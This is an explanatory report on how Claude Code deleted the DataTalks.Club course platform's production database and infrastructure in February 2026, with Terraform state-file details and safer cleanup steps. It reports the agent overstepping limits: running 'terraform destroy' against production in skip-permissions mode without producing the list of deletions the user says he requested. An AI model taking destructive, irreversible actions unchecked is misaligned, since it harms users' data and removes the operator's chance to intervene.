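# How Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club production database during the AI Shipping Labs migration

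## What happened on 26 and 27 February 2026

Late on 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live servers, network and database of the DataTalks.Club course platform, where students of free online courses submit their homework. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, had asked the agent to move the website of his newer project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. A setup mistake earlier that evening had created unwanted copies of existing infrastructure, and he thought the agent was deleting those. The backups he could see were deleted along with the database, but Amazon's support staff found one he could not see, and the platform came back online about a day later. Grigorev described the night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, *Alexey On Data*, on 6 March.

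### Grigorev and his two projects

Grigorev describes himself on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as a data scientist living in Berlin. In a later interview with Rootly, which sells software for managing outages, he said he began as a Java developer and later learned infrastructure work from a colleague who let him experiment on a test system (*Hey Claude, where's my database?*). During the pandemic he started a Slack community for people who kept asking him for career advice. It grew into DataTalks.Club, which offers events, a podcast and free courses under the name Zoomcamp. More than 100,000 people have signed up for the courses. His teaching includes Terraform, the tool that carried out the deletion.

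The machine learning course runs for 16 weeks and the data engineering course for nine, according to Kuka's *Guide to Free Online Courses at DataTalks.Club* (2024). Anyone can study the material alone, but students who join a live cohort also get homework, a project, and a certificate if they finish. The course platform keeps the records for all of this. It is a web application built on Django, a Python framework for websites, and it stores its data in Postgres, a common open-source database. Students use it to submit homework and projects, review each other's projects, and look up their rank on a leaderboard.

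A cohort of the Data Engineering Zoomcamp was in progress that February. The course had more than 25,000 sign-ups, but far fewer people were doing the graded work. Shortly before the first homework deadline, there were 1,042 people registered on the platform and 680 submissions, according to DataTalks.Club's course channel. The outage came in the last days before the fifth homework was due, at midnight on 1 March.

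AI Shipping Labs, a community for people who build things with AI, was much younger and did not launch publicly until 10 April. In February it had a static website on GitHub Pages, which serves fixed files and needs no database. Grigorev planned to first copy this site to S3 (Amazon's file storage), then move management of the domain name to Amazon, put up a new Django version at a secondary address, and switch the main address over once everything worked. Afterwards, he still thought the plan was reasonable and that the problem was how he had carried it out.

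### Claude Code, Terraform and the database service

Claude Code is a program in which one of Anthropic's Claude models reads files and runs commands on the user's computer. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the model picks a command, reads the output and picks the next one. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that users can set how often the agent must check with them before acting, and that some prefer to let it act freely to save time. The agent has whatever access the user's computer has. On Grigorev's machine, that included the Amazon account holding his production system, the live system that real users depend on.

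Terraform, from the company HashiCorp, creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure according to written configuration files. Each item it manages, such as a server, a network or a database, is a resource. Here is a simplified configuration for one database, with invented names:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  engine         = "postgres"
  instance_class = "db.t3.micro"
}
```

This asks for a small Postgres database under the label "courses". It does not identify any particular database in Amazon's data centres. That information sits in a second file, the state file, which Terraform writes once it has created the resource:

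```
{
  "mode": "managed",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "name": "courses",
  "instances": [
    { "attributes": { "id": "db-EXAMPLE123", "engine": "postgres" } }
  ]
}
```

The `id` ties the label to one real database. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and relied on tags attached to the cloud resources, but many resources cannot carry tags. By default, the state file is an ordinary file in the folder where the user runs Terraform.

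`terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and the existing infrastructure, then lists the changes needed to make the infrastructure match the configuration. `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes everything that Terraform manages in that folder. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends it for temporary infrastructure and notes that users typically won't want to use it on long-lived objects in production. Both `apply` and `destroy` normally list the planned changes and wait for someone to type "yes" before making them. The auto-approve option skips this confirmation.

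With the state file above in place and the database running, `plan` proposes no changes. If the file is missing, `plan` proposes creating a database even though one is already running, because no entry connects the label to it. `destroy` also relies on the state file, so the same command in the same folder deletes nothing if the file is empty and deletes the live database if the file is the real one. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resources in Terraform state* demonstrates the harmless case. After the user moves a server's entry into a state file in another folder, running `destroy` in the original folder destroys no resources. On 26 February, the state file in Grigorev's folder changed partway through the evening.

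The platform's database ran on Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS), which rents out databases and maintains the servers they run on. Every night at 2 AM, RDS took an automated snapshot of Grigorev's database, a complete copy from which it could build a new one. By default, RDS deletes these automated snapshots when someone deletes the database, as a former Amazon employee pointed out in dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Grigorev told Rootly that this was completely new to him.

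### The night and the following day

The times below are Grigorev's and are all approximate. He gives no time zone, but it is probably Central European Time, because he lives in Berlin and uses it in his course announcements.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February, 10 PM | Grigorev starts deploying the website changes with Terraform, on a new computer that lacks the state file. |
| 11 PM | Claude Code runs `terraform destroy`. The course platform goes down. Grigorev finds the database and every visible snapshot gone, and opens a support ticket with Amazon. |
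| Friday 27 February, midnight | He upgrades to a support plan with faster response times, which adds about 10% to his Amazon bill. |
| 12:30 AM | Amazon's support staff confirm that a snapshot still exists on their side. |
| 1 to 2 AM | He talks to a support engineer by phone, and the engineer passes the case to an internal team. |
| During the day | While he waits, he sets up new backups and protections against deletion. |
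| 10 PM | The database is back, and the platform returns online. |

The deletion came about an hour after the first Terraform run. In that hour Grigorev noticed that Terraform was creating far too many resources, stopped it, set Claude to remove the surplus, and went to his old computer to fetch the missing state file. No alarm went off. He opened the course platform in his browser and it would not load, so he checked Amazon's web console, found the infrastructure missing, and asked Claude where the database was. Claude replied that the database had been deleted. Grigorev told Rootly that he was not worried at first because he was counting on the 2 AM backup.

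Grigorev writes that Amazon restored the snapshot exactly 24 hours after the deletion, but his timeline puts the deletion at 11 PM and the restoration at 10 PM the next day, 23 hours later. He still had to rebuild the database from the snapshot before the site could work, so his account supports only a rough estimate of about a day for the recovery.

### What the command destroyed

Grigorev lists five losses from the Amazon console:

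- the RDS database;
- the virtual private cloud, a private network that shielded the platform's machines from the open internet;
- the ECS cluster, which ran the Django application in containers (packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run);
- the load balancers, which receive visitors' requests and pass them on to the running application;
- the bastion host, the one machine through which an administrator could enter the private network.

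Grigorev could replace most of this. Networks and load balancers store no data, so Terraform can rebuild them from the configuration files. He started rebuilding that same night, while Amazon's engineers were looking for his data, and merged several load balancers into one. He describes the rebuilding as fairly quick.

No configuration file could restore what students had entered in the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course run on the platform. After the recovery, Grigorev counted 1,943,200 rows in one table, `courses_answer`. The table's name suggests that each row is one student's answer to one homework question. Grigorev says the database is not huge.

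The development system had no second copy of the data to restore from. The setup instructions that DataTalks.Club publishes with the platform's code have the administrator create two databases, `dev` and `prod`, on the same RDS server. Grigorev confirmed to Rootly that he separated development from production only by using separate databases, and that a single Terraform state file covered both, so one `destroy` deleted everything.

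The lectures are on YouTube, and the course notes and platform code are on GitHub, so none of these were at risk. The deleted database held the record of what participants had done, which Amazon's support staff later restored. While waiting, Grigorev began working out how to reconstruct that record for the current Data Engineering cohort, whose participants were on the final modules. He expected the records for older courses to be lost permanently.

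### Which site went down

Some press coverage wrongly reported that the agent wiped both AI Shipping Labs and DataTalks.Club. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reported "a full wipe of the setup for both sites". Smith (2026), an AI-generated news article, makes the same error and introduces Grigorev only as the founder of AI Shipping Labs. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, names only DataTalks.Club in its heading for the incident but reprints the uncorrected Tom's Hardware article underneath.

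Grigorev's post and his announcement on X, which the blog post *Claude Code wiped entire production database* reproduces, both say that the agent wiped the infrastructure of one site, the DataTalks.Club course platform. The technical details support this. The AI Shipping Labs site that he was trying to move was on GitHub Pages, outside Amazon's cloud, so the command could not reach it. The state file he fetched from his old computer described the DataTalks.Club infrastructure as it stood before he tried to add the new site. Grigorev doesn't say in either account what happened to the infrastructure that Claude Code had set up for AI Shipping Labs that evening, but it was about an hour old.

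The mistake is understandable, because Grigorev meant the two projects to share a network and a reader of his post could assume they already did. Nolan is unclear in a different way, writing that Grigorev was updating a new website when the system began destroying "the site's live environment", which suggests that the new site was the one destroyed.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, misreports the outcome in its AI incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), says that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data" but leaves out that he got the data back.

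### Where the account comes from

Nearly everything known about the night comes from Grigorev, through the March post and the Rootly interview. He has not published a log of the session, but a few fragments of what the agent wrote circulated. In a Hacker News thread that survives in a copy on frontpage, one commenter quoted the agent, probably from a screenshot, as reporting "No snapshots found. The database is completely lost." Anthropic had not answered Nolan's request for comment when her article went to press on 18 March.

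The two accounts agree on the order of events but differ on details that a log could help settle. In the post, the agent justifies `terraform destroy` by saying that it would be cleaner and simpler than deleting resources individually. In the interview, Grigorev has it saying that deleting them one by one is boring, so he is plainly paraphrasing in at least one account. He says only in the interview that Claude Code was running in skip-permissions mode, which lets it execute commands without asking the user first, and that he had told it not to touch production. Both details matter a good deal for deciding who was at fault, but they rest on his recollection.

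Some outside evidence supports his account. The published code shows a platform built the way he describes, with a Postgres database on RDS behind a bastion host. The DataTalks.Club course channel shared the post with students as being about "the database incident last week", and those students could tell whether the site had been down. Several Hacker News commenters suspected him of using the story to promote his newsletter and courses, and he does have both to promote. But he teaches Terraform, so he would gain little by inventing a story in which he loses his own database to it, and in the post he blames himself more than the software.

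Neither the post nor the interview names the Claude model that was running. Claude Code works with more than one model, so the decisions it made that night cannot be attributed to a particular version.

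## Adding a second site from a new computer

Before any command ran that evening, Grigorev decided to add AI Shipping Labs to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Claude advised against this. Grigorev also started work on a new laptop without checking that it had Terraform's state file. Either choice alone would probably have done no harm that night. With the right state file, the shared project would have produced a short plan for the new site, and a separate project would not have needed the old state file. Together, the two choices led Terraform to start building the course platform a second time.

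### Claude's advice and the $5 to $10 saving

A Terraform project is a folder of configuration files with its own state file. The course platform's project included a private network and a bastion host, and Grigorev saw no reason to pay for a second set. He told Claude to put everything into the existing project. He recalled to Rootly that Claude advised creating a new Terraform project for the new site. In the March post, Grigorev estimated that sharing the project saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and conceded that it added complexity and risk because it mixed changes to the new site with changes to the old one.

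Most of that saving must have come from the bastion. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, doesn't charge for a private network itself, though it charges for some optional components, according to its *What is Amazon VPC?*. A bastion needs a public internet address, which AWS has priced at $0.005 an hour since February 2024, or about $3.65 a month. The rest would be rent for a small server. Grigorev planned to move the static site first, and S3 can serve that without a bastion, so the saving would have begun only with the Django version.

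He could also have had the saving and followed Claude's advice. A second project can put its machines in an existing network as long as it has the network's identifiers, and Terraform has a feature for looking them up. HashiCorp documents it for state files in S3. Here is an example with invented names:

```
data "terraform_remote_state" "courses" {
  backend = "s3"
  config = {
    bucket = "example-terraform-state"
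    key    = "courses/terraform.tfstate"
    region = "eu-west-1"
  }
}
```

A `data` block only reads information. This one lets the new site's configuration use values that the course platform's project publishes, such as the ID of a subnet (a section of the private network). The network is recorded only in the course platform's state file, so running `destroy` in the new project would delete the new site but not the network. The lookup would not have worked that evening because the course platform's state file was not in S3, but Grigorev could have copied the ID from Amazon's web console into the configuration.

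### Degrees of separation

HashiCorp's *Workspace Best Practices* recommends splitting infrastructure across state files because any operation can affect other resources in the same file. The guide is for customers of HashiCorp's hosted service, but the reasoning applies to any Terraform user. It goes further than Claude's advice by recommending that a database be kept apart from the servers of the same application, because Terraform can recreate a server but not the data. It also recommends keeping resources that rarely change, such as networks and databases, apart from those that change every day. By those standards, the course platform's project already had too much in one state file, which covered its network, servers and database for both development and production.

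The options differ in how much a mistaken `destroy` could delete while someone is working on the new site:

| Arrangement | What the command could delete | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One project, one state file | Both sites | None |
| One project, a separate state file for each copy of a site | The copy currently selected | No money, but the user must check which copy is selected |
| Separate projects, shared network | The new site | No money, a few more lines of configuration |
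| Separate projects, separate networks | The new site | $5 to $10 a month, by Grigorev's estimate |
| Separate Amazon accounts | The new site, if the user's credentials work only in its account | A second network and bastion, more administration, and a second support fee if both accounts need support |

Terraform workspaces keep separate state files within one project, and the user switches between them with a command. They suit copies of the same system, such as development and production, but not two different websites, because every workspace uses the same configuration.

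A separate AWS account gives the firmest boundary because Amazon enforces it. AWS recommends separate accounts so that a misconfiguration in one cannot affect systems in another. HashiCorp says they are commonly used to keep test systems away from production. It also documents an optional setting, `allowed_account_ids`, which restricts Terraform to listed accounts "to prevent potential destruction of a live environment". These protections don't help much if one laptop holds credentials for every account and the agent can use them all.

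In dsr12's Hacker News thread, the commenter fny put merging the two projects first in a list of Grigorev's errors. Another commenter, wackget, asked why such a small site used AWS or Terraform at all, when a $5 server and half an hour of setup would do. With a single server, Grigorev would not have needed a Terraform state file, but a careless command could still have wiped the server.

### What the saving was worth

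The support upgrade added about 10% to Grigorev's Amazon bill, which he has not published. The upgrade costs more than sharing saved once the monthly bill passes $50 if he was saving $5, or $100 if he was saving $10.

Grigorev told Rootly that he had bought "Business Plus", which is presumably the plan AWS sells as Business Support+. AWS lists it at $29 a month per account or 9% of the first $10,000 of monthly charges, whichever is greater, so even the minimum is about three to six times the saving. If "about 10%" is accurate, Grigorev was probably paying AWS around $300 a month or more, since $29 is 10% of $290, and the saving was at most about 3% of that.

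His post calls the plan "Business Support", the name of an older plan that AWS is phasing out. If he meant the older plan, its cost would still cancel the saving. When AWS announced the new plan, it described the $29 minimum as 71% lower than the old one, which puts the old minimum at about $100 a month.

Sharing the project did not make the deletion inevitable, so it would be unfair to count the whole support fee as a cost of sharing. Grigorev was in effect weighing a saving of $60 to $120 a year against a small chance of losing two and a half years of student records. Many people running a free course platform would take a small risk to save money, but separate projects on a shared network would have kept the saving and removed most of the risk.

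### Local and remote state

Terraform's backend setting determines where it keeps its state file. The default, according to HashiCorp's *Backend block configuration overview*, is the `local` backend, which stores the state in a file on the user's disk. A remote backend keeps it in shared storage such as S3, so every computer with access works from the same record. HashiCorp considers the local file fine for getting started but recommends remote state for teams, and one person working on two computers has much the same problem as a team.

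Grigorev's state was on his old computer, though he thought it was already in S3. He could easily have gone a long time without noticing, because Terraform behaves almost the same whether the state is stored locally or in S3, until the user changes machines. He doesn't explain how the configuration files reached the new laptop without the state file. He may have downloaded them from a code repository. Developers usually keep state files out of repositories because they can contain passwords.

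When Terraform makes a plan, it queries Amazon only about the resources listed in the state file. On the new laptop that list was empty, so Terraform proposed to create the whole course platform as well as the new site.

### The plan with a hundred resources

Grigorev told Rootly that the plan came to a hundred resources when he expected "five or six". Both figures are probably rounded, but they fit the explanation. If the new site needed five resources and the course platform had 95, the last line of the plan would have looked like this with the correct state file:

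```
Plan: 5 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

And like this with an empty one:

```
Plan: 100 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Neither plan deletes anything, so a person who checks only for deletions would accept both. The warning is the number of additions, which helps only someone who knows roughly what it should be. Grigorev knew, but Claude Code was in skip-permissions mode, so `apply` was already running by the time he had taken in the number. Another Hacker News commenter, grizmaldi, objected that the whole point of having two steps is to check the plan before applying it, whether a person or a bot types the commands.

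He stopped the agent and asked why it was creating so many resources. He reports that Claude said Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. That was correct and led him to the missing state file. One commenter, yomismoaqui, had only experimented with Terraform but had worried about exactly this situation.

In a separate project, starting with an empty state file would have been correct, because none of the new site existed yet. Terraform would have proposed the five or six resources Grigorev expected, leaving him no duplicates to clean up and no reason to fetch anything from the old computer that night. The missing state file would still have been a problem the next time he changed the course platform from the new laptop, but he might have been more careful when working on the platform itself.

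### What the interrupted apply left behind

Grigorev says he cancelled the `apply` quickly, but Terraform had already created some resources. Terraform works on up to ten resources at a time by default, and cancelling does not remove the ones it has finished. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* warns that Terraform cannot automatically roll back a partly completed `apply`.

The way the user stops the command affects the state file. In carrymec's *How do I get interrupt execution results and then resume apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, the user apparentlymart explains that after one interrupt, Terraform halts current operations as soon as it can and saves a partial state. If interrupted again, it quits at once, probably leaving an incomplete state file that someone has to repair by hand. Another user, mapi, tested a single interrupt and found that Terraform finished creating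 the current resource before it stopped.

Grigorev doesn't say which of these happened. He was stopping Claude Code, which was running Terraform, so he may not know. If Terraform shut down properly, the new laptop now had a state file listing exactly the resources this run had created. If it didn't, some new resources could have been running in Amazon's cloud with no entry in any state file. He gives no count or list of what Terraform created. Amazon may also have rejected some requests, since HashiCorp lists duplicate resource names among the common causes of errors during `apply`.

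His Amazon account now held the original course platform and a partial copy of it. The original's state file was on the old computer, and the copy's was on the new one. Both files used the same labels because they came from the same configuration. The `courses` entry in each file would refer to a different database, and the two could be told apart only by their IDs.

### Moving Terraform to a new computer safely

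The safe order is to find the state file, move it, check that Terraform recognises the existing infrastructure, and only then add something new.

You can **find the state file** by checking the configuration on the old computer for a `backend` block. If there isn't one, the state is local, normally in a file called `terraform.tfstate` in the project folder. Running `terraform state list` there prints the resources in the current state, which should include the production database. A project with a remote backend also has a file at `.terraform/terraform.tfstate`. It holds the settings for connecting to the backend and, as HashiCorp's *What is the .terraform/terraform.tfstate File* explains, is not the state file despite its name.

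**Move it.** Still on the old computer, make a backup copy of the state file, which HashiCorp strongly recommends before any change of backend. It is safest to keep the copy outside the project folder, where nobody can mistake it for the current state. Then create an S3 bucket (a storage container for files) and add a block like this to the configuration:

```
terraform {
  backend "s3" {
    bucket       = "example-terraform-state"
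    key          = "courses/terraform.tfstate"
    region       = "eu-west-1"
    use_lockfile = true
  }
}
```

The `key` is the path of the state file within the bucket. The next step is to run `terraform init -migrate-state`. According to IBM's support instructions, Terraform then detects the new backend, prompts for confirmation, and copies the local state into the bucket.

**The first plan on the new computer should be empty.** The engineer fetches the updated configuration, runs `terraform init` to connect to the bucket, and then runs `terraform plan`. Nothing about the course platform is supposed to change at this point. A few small differences might mean that someone changed a setting by hand in Amazon's console, and the engineer should explain them before running `apply`. If Terraform proposes to create the whole platform, it is reading the wrong state file, and the engineer should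 stop. Grigorev skipped this check, which would have exposed the missing state file before Terraform created anything.

**The new site should have its own project**, with a different `key` for its state file. Its first plan should contain only the new site's resources. `terraform plan -out` saves the plan to a file, and applying that file makes exactly the changes it contains. Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt, so the plan should be read before it is applied.

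The `use_lockfile` line in the example turns on locking, which stops two Terraform runs from changing the same state at once. HashiCorp leaves it off by default. Older guides often use DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, for locking, but HashiCorp has deprecated that method and plans to remove it. AWS's *Backend best practices* also recommends the S3 lock file, which requires Terraform 1.10 or later. Locking would not have helped Grigorev that night, because his two computers had separate state files. It is more useful for someone who might run Terraform in one window while an agent runs it in another.

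HashiCorp also highly recommends turning on versioning for the bucket, which keeps earlier copies of each file, so the user can recover the state after a mistake. Terraform's credentials do not need permission to delete the state file, because Terraform never deletes it.

Remote state prevents accidental duplicates, but it doesn't protect against `destroy`. With the state in S3, running `destroy` in the course platform's project would target the production database from any computer with the right credentials, which makes separate projects more important.

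### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev moved the Terraform state to S3 on 27 February, while waiting for Amazon to restore the database. He described this as the most important of his preventive measures, because it removed the condition that had produced the duplicates. Later he gave the new site its own Terraform project, as Claude had originally suggested, so that one site could stay up if the other went down.

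In March he was still considering separate Amazon accounts for AI Shipping Labs' development and production systems before anything launched. By the time of the Rootly interview, he had kept everything in the same account because he did not want the extra administration for one person. He said he would "absolutely" use separate accounts for development and production if each service had its own team. He also thought it was good practice to use Atlantis, a tool that can require approval for every production change, but he would have been approving his own requests.

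Stopping at a separate project is reasonable for the new site, since it avoids the mistake that started the trouble and costs almost nothing. It does less for the course platform. Grigorev said development and production should ideally be fully separate there, but he didn't want to pay too much for it. Full separation would require a second database server, since both databases run on one. Moving the existing server into its own Terraform project, as HashiCorp recommends, would take only some time and would protect the student records from a `destroy` meant for the rest of the platform. Grigorev doesn't mention having done this.

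## Removing the duplicates without touching production

Grigorev wanted to delete the partial copy of the course platform and keep the original. If Terraform had shut down properly, the state file on his new laptop listed only the copy, so `terraform destroy` would at first have been the right command. Claude started with a different tool and switched to `terraform destroy` only after replacing that state file with the one for production.

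### Deleting by identifier

The AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line tool, sends requests straight to Amazon without going through Terraform. Grigorev told Claude to use it to work out which resources were new and which belonged to production. A deletion looks like this, with an invented identifier:

```
aws ec2 delete-vpc --vpc-id vpc-COPY01
```

This command can delete only the private network it names, regardless of which state file is in the folder. The hard part is choosing the right identifier. Amazon's listings would have shown the copies next to the originals, with many of the same settings. Creation times would have separated some of them, since the copies were less than an hour old. The laptop's new state file was a better guide, because it held the copies' identifiers. Grigorev doesn't explain in either of his accounts of the incident how Claude told them apart.

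According to the post, Claude told Grigorev that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded correct to him. In dsr12's Hacker News thread, x3n0ph3n3 counted Grigorev's failure to confirm the list of duplicates among that night's mistakes. There is no sign that this stage damaged production, since Grigorev found the platform down only after `destroy` had run, but he was not watching the site closely.

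Deleting cloud resources one at a time is slow because many of them depend on each other. Mintlify's *Destroy*, a third-party guide to the Terraform command, includes a typical error, `DependencyViolation`, which appears when someone tries to delete a set of firewall rules without first deleting the server that uses them. Claude may have run into something similar, but Grigorev doesn't give the error messages.

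His accounts also differ on when the deletion ran into trouble. In the interview, some resources did not delete cleanly, so Claude offered to remove them individually with the AWS CLI. In the post, Claude was already using the AWS CLI when it reported that it could not finish, so it switched to `destroy`.

### The archive from the old computer

While Claude was deleting resources, Grigorev went to his old computer, archived the whole Terraform folder, including the production state file, and transferred it to the new laptop. He thought the cleanup had finished, and he pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. This was a sensible use of the archive because the production state file was, in effect, a list of everything Claude must not delete.

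Claude unpacked the archive into the folder where it was running Terraform. The state file from the old computer would have had the same default name as the one already there, and it replaced that file without Grigorev noticing. The file from the old computer was the accurate record of the production system, though Grigorev calls it an "older" state file.

Grigorev doesn't say why Claude unpacked the archive there. Claude may have done it because putting the production state file back in the project folder was the correct fix for the original problem, provided the archive had not also overwritten the new site's configuration. The file did belong in that folder, but only after the cleanup. Grigorev told Rootly that his mistake was mentioning the archive before checking that Claude was done.

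Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, points out that anyone could replace the active state file in the middle of an improvised job, and treats this as a separate weakness from keeping the state on one machine. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork, which sells a product meant to prevent such accidents, but the point is sound. Unpacking the archive changed what every later Terraform command in the folder would act on, even though the step looks harmless.

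### One command, two state files

Suppose the interrupted `apply` had managed to create a private network and a load balancer. A shortened version of the laptop's state file, with invented values, would look like this:

```
{
  "serial": 4,
  "lineage": "NEW-LAPTOP",
  "resources": [
    { "type": "aws_vpc", "name": "main",
      "instances": [{ "attributes": { "id": "vpc-COPY01" } }] },
    { "type": "aws_lb", "name": "web",
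      "instances": [{ "attributes": { "id": "lb-COPY02" } }] }
  ]
}
```

The state file in the archive describes production:

```
{
  "serial": 212,
  "lineage": "OLD-COMPUTER",
  "resources": [
    { "type": "aws_vpc", "name": "main",
      "instances": [{ "attributes": { "id": "vpc-LIVE01" } }] },
    { "type": "aws_lb", "name": "web",
      "instances": [{ "attributes": { "id": "lb-LIVE02" } }] },
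    { "type": "aws_db_instance", "name": "courses",
      "instances": [{ "attributes": { "id": "db-EXAMPLE123" } }] }
  ]
}
```

The user types `terraform destroy` in either case, without naming a file or a resource, but the results differ:

| State file in the folder | `terraform destroy` deletes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop's own | `vpc-COPY01`, `lb-COPY02` | The whole production system |
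| The one from the archive | `vpc-LIVE01`, `lb-LIVE02`, `db-EXAMPLE123` | Both duplicates |

The second row describes what happened to Grigorev. Claude Code ran `destroy` to remove the duplicates, but the production state file had no entries for them, so the command could not remove any that were left. Any remaining duplicates could have kept running and costing money. Grigorev doesn't say whether he found any afterwards.

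According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform compares its state with the real infrastructure before any operation. This check can detect that a listed resource has disappeared, but not that the user meant a different one. Here it would only have confirmed that the production network and database existed, so Terraform had no error to report.

Terraform also keeps a backup of the previous state in `terraform.tfstate.backup`, but it makes that backup only when it writes a new state itself, not when someone unpacks an archive. Unless someone had already copied the laptop's state file, the list of duplicates was probably gone.

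### Should Terraform remove what Terraform created?

In the post, Claude said it was switching to `destroy` because the resources had been created through Terraform, so removing them the same way would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this was logical, and part of it was. Terraform had created the duplicates, and it is good at the job that was giving Claude trouble. HashiCorp explains that Terraform works out how resources depend on each other and changes them in the right order.

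But Terraform had created the production system too, so that reason by itself would justify deleting the course platform as well as the copy. The argument also had to assume that the state file in the folder listed only the duplicates, which neither Claude nor Grigorev stated.

That was probably true just after Grigorev cancelled the `apply`, since Terraform updates the state as each operation succeeds, according to course notes from the training company KodeKloud. It became false when Claude unpacked the archive. Grigorev told Rootly he had been confident that cleaning up from a new, empty state would not touch production. He was right about the new state file, but the one from the archive had replaced it.

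In the Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, aldarisbm argued that Grigorev should have let the `apply` finish and then run `destroy` immediately. Terraform would have created whatever it could, failed on anything that conflicted with an existing resource, and then removed what it had created. That would have been cleaner than guessing which resources were new. Grigorev was still right to stop the `apply`, because letting it run would only have created more duplicates. He could have run `destroy` from the partial state.

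Another commenter there, renewiltord, saw no use for `destroy` in routine work and preferred to delete a resource's definition from the configuration and run `apply`. HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* documents that method, along with a `-target` option that limits `destroy` to chosen resources. Neither would have been safe after the swap, because both identify resources by label and the labels were the same in both state files. In the example, `terraform destroy -target aws_vpc.main` deletes the duplicate network with one state file and the live network with the other.

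Deleting resources with the AWS CLI was clumsier, but Claude had to specify each one by its identifier. When Claude switched to `destroy`, it gave up that safeguard and relied entirely on the state file, which it had replaced shortly before.

### Who chose `destroy`

In the post, Claude announces that it will run `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev writes that he "didn't stop the agent". In the interview, Claude asks whether it should run the command, and Grigorev recalls thinking that it made sense: "Let's nuke it." Later in the interview, he again says only that he saw Claude run the command and didn't stop it.

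In its summary above the transcript, Rootly says Grigorev approved the command. The commenter fny said the same in dsr12's thread, then quoted the passage where Grigorev says only that he let it run. Both versions could be true if Grigorev thought "Let's nuke it" but never typed it. Claude was in skip-permissions mode and did not need an answer, so he could have agreed with the plan without giving an instruction. It is unclear whether Claude asked him and waited for a reply.

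In both accounts, he knew about the command and was willing to let it run because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. He would therefore probably have approved `terraform destroy` if asked, so the request needed to show him which resources it would delete.

His earlier instructions are also much stricter in the interview than in the post. In the interview, he says he told Claude explicitly that this was production, that it must delete only the new resources, and that it should show him the list first. In the post, he says he asked Claude to tell the two sets apart and wanted to delete only the duplicates. He doesn't mention asking for a list there, and he describes Claude reporting that it had identified the duplicates when it was already deleting them. If he did ask for the list, Claude either ignored the instruction or showed him one he doesn't mention in either account.

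The request for a list concerned the first round of deletions. He does not ask for a new one in either account when Claude changes method, although Terraform could have produced it with one command, `terraform plan -destroy`, and it would have included the production database. Afterwards, the agent reported, "Everything was destroyed. Your production database is GONE," according to a screenshot that the commenter hahajk quoted in the thread on frontpage.

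### The checks that unpacking skipped

Terraform can detect when one state file is about to replace an unrelated one. Each state has a lineage, which is a unique ID that Terraform assigns when it creates the state and then keeps, and a serial, which is a number that goes up with each new version. The two files in the example have different lineages because Terraform created them separately.

The command `terraform state push` copies a state file to where the project stores its state, after comparing the lineage and serial of the two states. According to HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking*, Terraform rejects the push if the lineages differ, because the user is very likely modifying a different state. It also rejects the push if the destination has the higher serial, because that means someone has changed the state since the incoming copy. The `-force` option turns off both checks. HashiCorp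 calls pushing state by hand extremely dangerous even with the checks on, and recommends making a backup before forcing it.

In the example, the incoming production file has serial 212 and the laptop's file has serial 4, so the production file looks newer and the serial check would have allowed the replacement. The lineage check would have stopped it.

HashiCorp's developers had a similar accident in mind. In the forum thread *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file*, apparentlymart explains that Terraform 0.8 and earlier required people to give the state's location on the command line, so they could accidentally overwrite the production state with the one for staging, a rehearsal copy of the system. Modern projects usually set the location in their configuration, which makes that mistake less likely. On 26 February, the production state overwrote a disposable one instead.

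Claude's unpacking avoided the check because the program that opens an archive doesn't compare lineages. The next Terraform command then read the file it found. Fee (2026), in *updating state in a remote backend*, points out that a project with local state has no separate remote copy to conflict with. But the check isn't limited to remote storage. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, the command can also write to local state, so it should have refused the file on Grigorev's laptop too, although copying the file is easier with local state.

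Remote state would have made the unpacking less dangerous, because Terraform would have read its state from the S3 bucket. HashiCorp's *Terraform now ignores terraform.tfstate file starting with v1.1.7* confirms that remote runs on the company's hosted service ignore a stray local state file.

### A safer cleanup

The safest approach is to finish the cleanup before moving the production state, and to stop the agent while checking what is left. These commands assume that the laptop still has its own state file and that `old-terraform.zip` contains the production files:

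```
cp terraform.tfstate ../duplicates.tfstate
unzip old-terraform.zip -d ../old-terraform

terraform state list
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.tfplan
terraform show cleanup.tfplan
```

The first line saves a copy of the list of duplicates. The second unpacks the archive into a separate folder for comparison, so it doesn't replace anything. Nobody should run `apply` or `destroy` in that folder.

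In the example, `terraform state list` prints two labels for the laptop's file:

```
aws_lb.web
aws_vpc.main
```

A third line for the `courses` database would be a reason to stop and investigate. A short list is not proof that the right file is in place, because the labels would look the same for production. The plan gives the identifiers:

```
  # aws_vpc.main will be destroyed
  - resource "aws_vpc" "main" {
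      - id = "vpc-COPY01" -> null
    }
```

The next step is to look for each identifier in the production state file:

```
grep "vpc-COPY01" ../old-terraform/terraform.tfstate
```

This should print nothing. If it prints a match, the plan may be about to delete part of production, and nobody should apply it until they have explained the match. Grigorev wanted the archive for this comparison. The archived state file may be out of date, so the database and network identifiers are also worth checking in Amazon's console.

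Only then should the user run the saved plan:

```
terraform apply cleanup.tfplan
```

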